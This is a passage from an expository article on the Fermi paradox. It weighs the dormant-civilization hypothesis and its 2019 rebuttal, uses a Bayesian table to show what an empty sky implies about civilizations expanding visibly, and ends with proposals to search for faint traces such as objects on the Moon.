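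Such a civilization would still be ambitious in Olson's sense, even while it used almost no resources. Waiting suits a single dominant agent better than a group of competitors, because a competitor that slept during a race for unclaimed stars would lose them to its rivals.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation is wrong for today's universe. A computer can pass the disorder it creates to other physical systems that are still far from their most disordered state, rather than release its waste heat into the cosmic background. Waiting for the background to cool does not improve the transfer to those systems. If they are right, civilizations have no need to sleep, which removes the main reason for the hypothesis.

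Dormant maximizers might still be visible. Galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so a civilization that wanted their matter later would have to collect it early. Stars are also using up their hydrogen. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of it into energy, so the loss would be small for a civilization that could convert the remaining mass by other means. But a civilization that relied on fusion would want to put the stars out to save their fuel. We see ordinary stars in every direction, which counts against dormant civilizations of that kind within view.

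### How much an empty sky counts

Astronomers can constrain how often visible expanders appear. That rate is the rate at which technological civilizations arise multiplied by the fraction that expand visibly. There would be one expander per billion galaxies if one civilization arose per billion galaxies and all of them expanded, or if one arose per thousand galaxies and one in a million expanded. The sky would look the same in both cases, so the rate of visible expanders alone can't show whether most civilizations expand or almost none do.

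The table shows how much an empty sky should reduce confidence that most civilizations become visibly ambitious. It starts from even odds. It assumes that the chance of an empty sky and an untouched galaxy is only 1 per cent if technological life is common and mostly ambitious, and 100 per cent if life is rare or stays at home.

| Earlier confidence that technological life is rare | Confidence in widespread ambition after seeing an empty sky |
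|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 0% | 1% |

The empty sky should lead someone who is sure that life is common to nearly abandon the idea that most civilizations expand visibly, but someone who already thinks life is very rare learns almost nothing from it. Evidence about how easily life begins, such as a second origin of life on Mars, could therefore change the argument more than another survey of galaxies, though it would not show how often simple life develops technology.

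An empty sky does not clearly favour either of Olson's two arguments over the other. Competition gives civilizations a reason to expand without waiting, but their expansion may not be visible. The colonists Hanson described in 1998 left most of each star's energy unused, so the regions behind their frontier could look natural. A dominant agent can wait, hide or take only what it needs. Either argument leads to an observable prediction only if we also assume that civilizations use their resources in ways we can detect from a distance.

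Ivliev concludes that searches should pay more attention to small, faint traces. He cites a proposal by Paul Davies and Robert Wagner to search photographs of the Moon for alien objects, because even one would be decisive evidence. A probe there would show that somebody had crossed interstellar space, but not that they wanted all the resources within reach, since a civilization that sends one quiet probe to each star may want only information.
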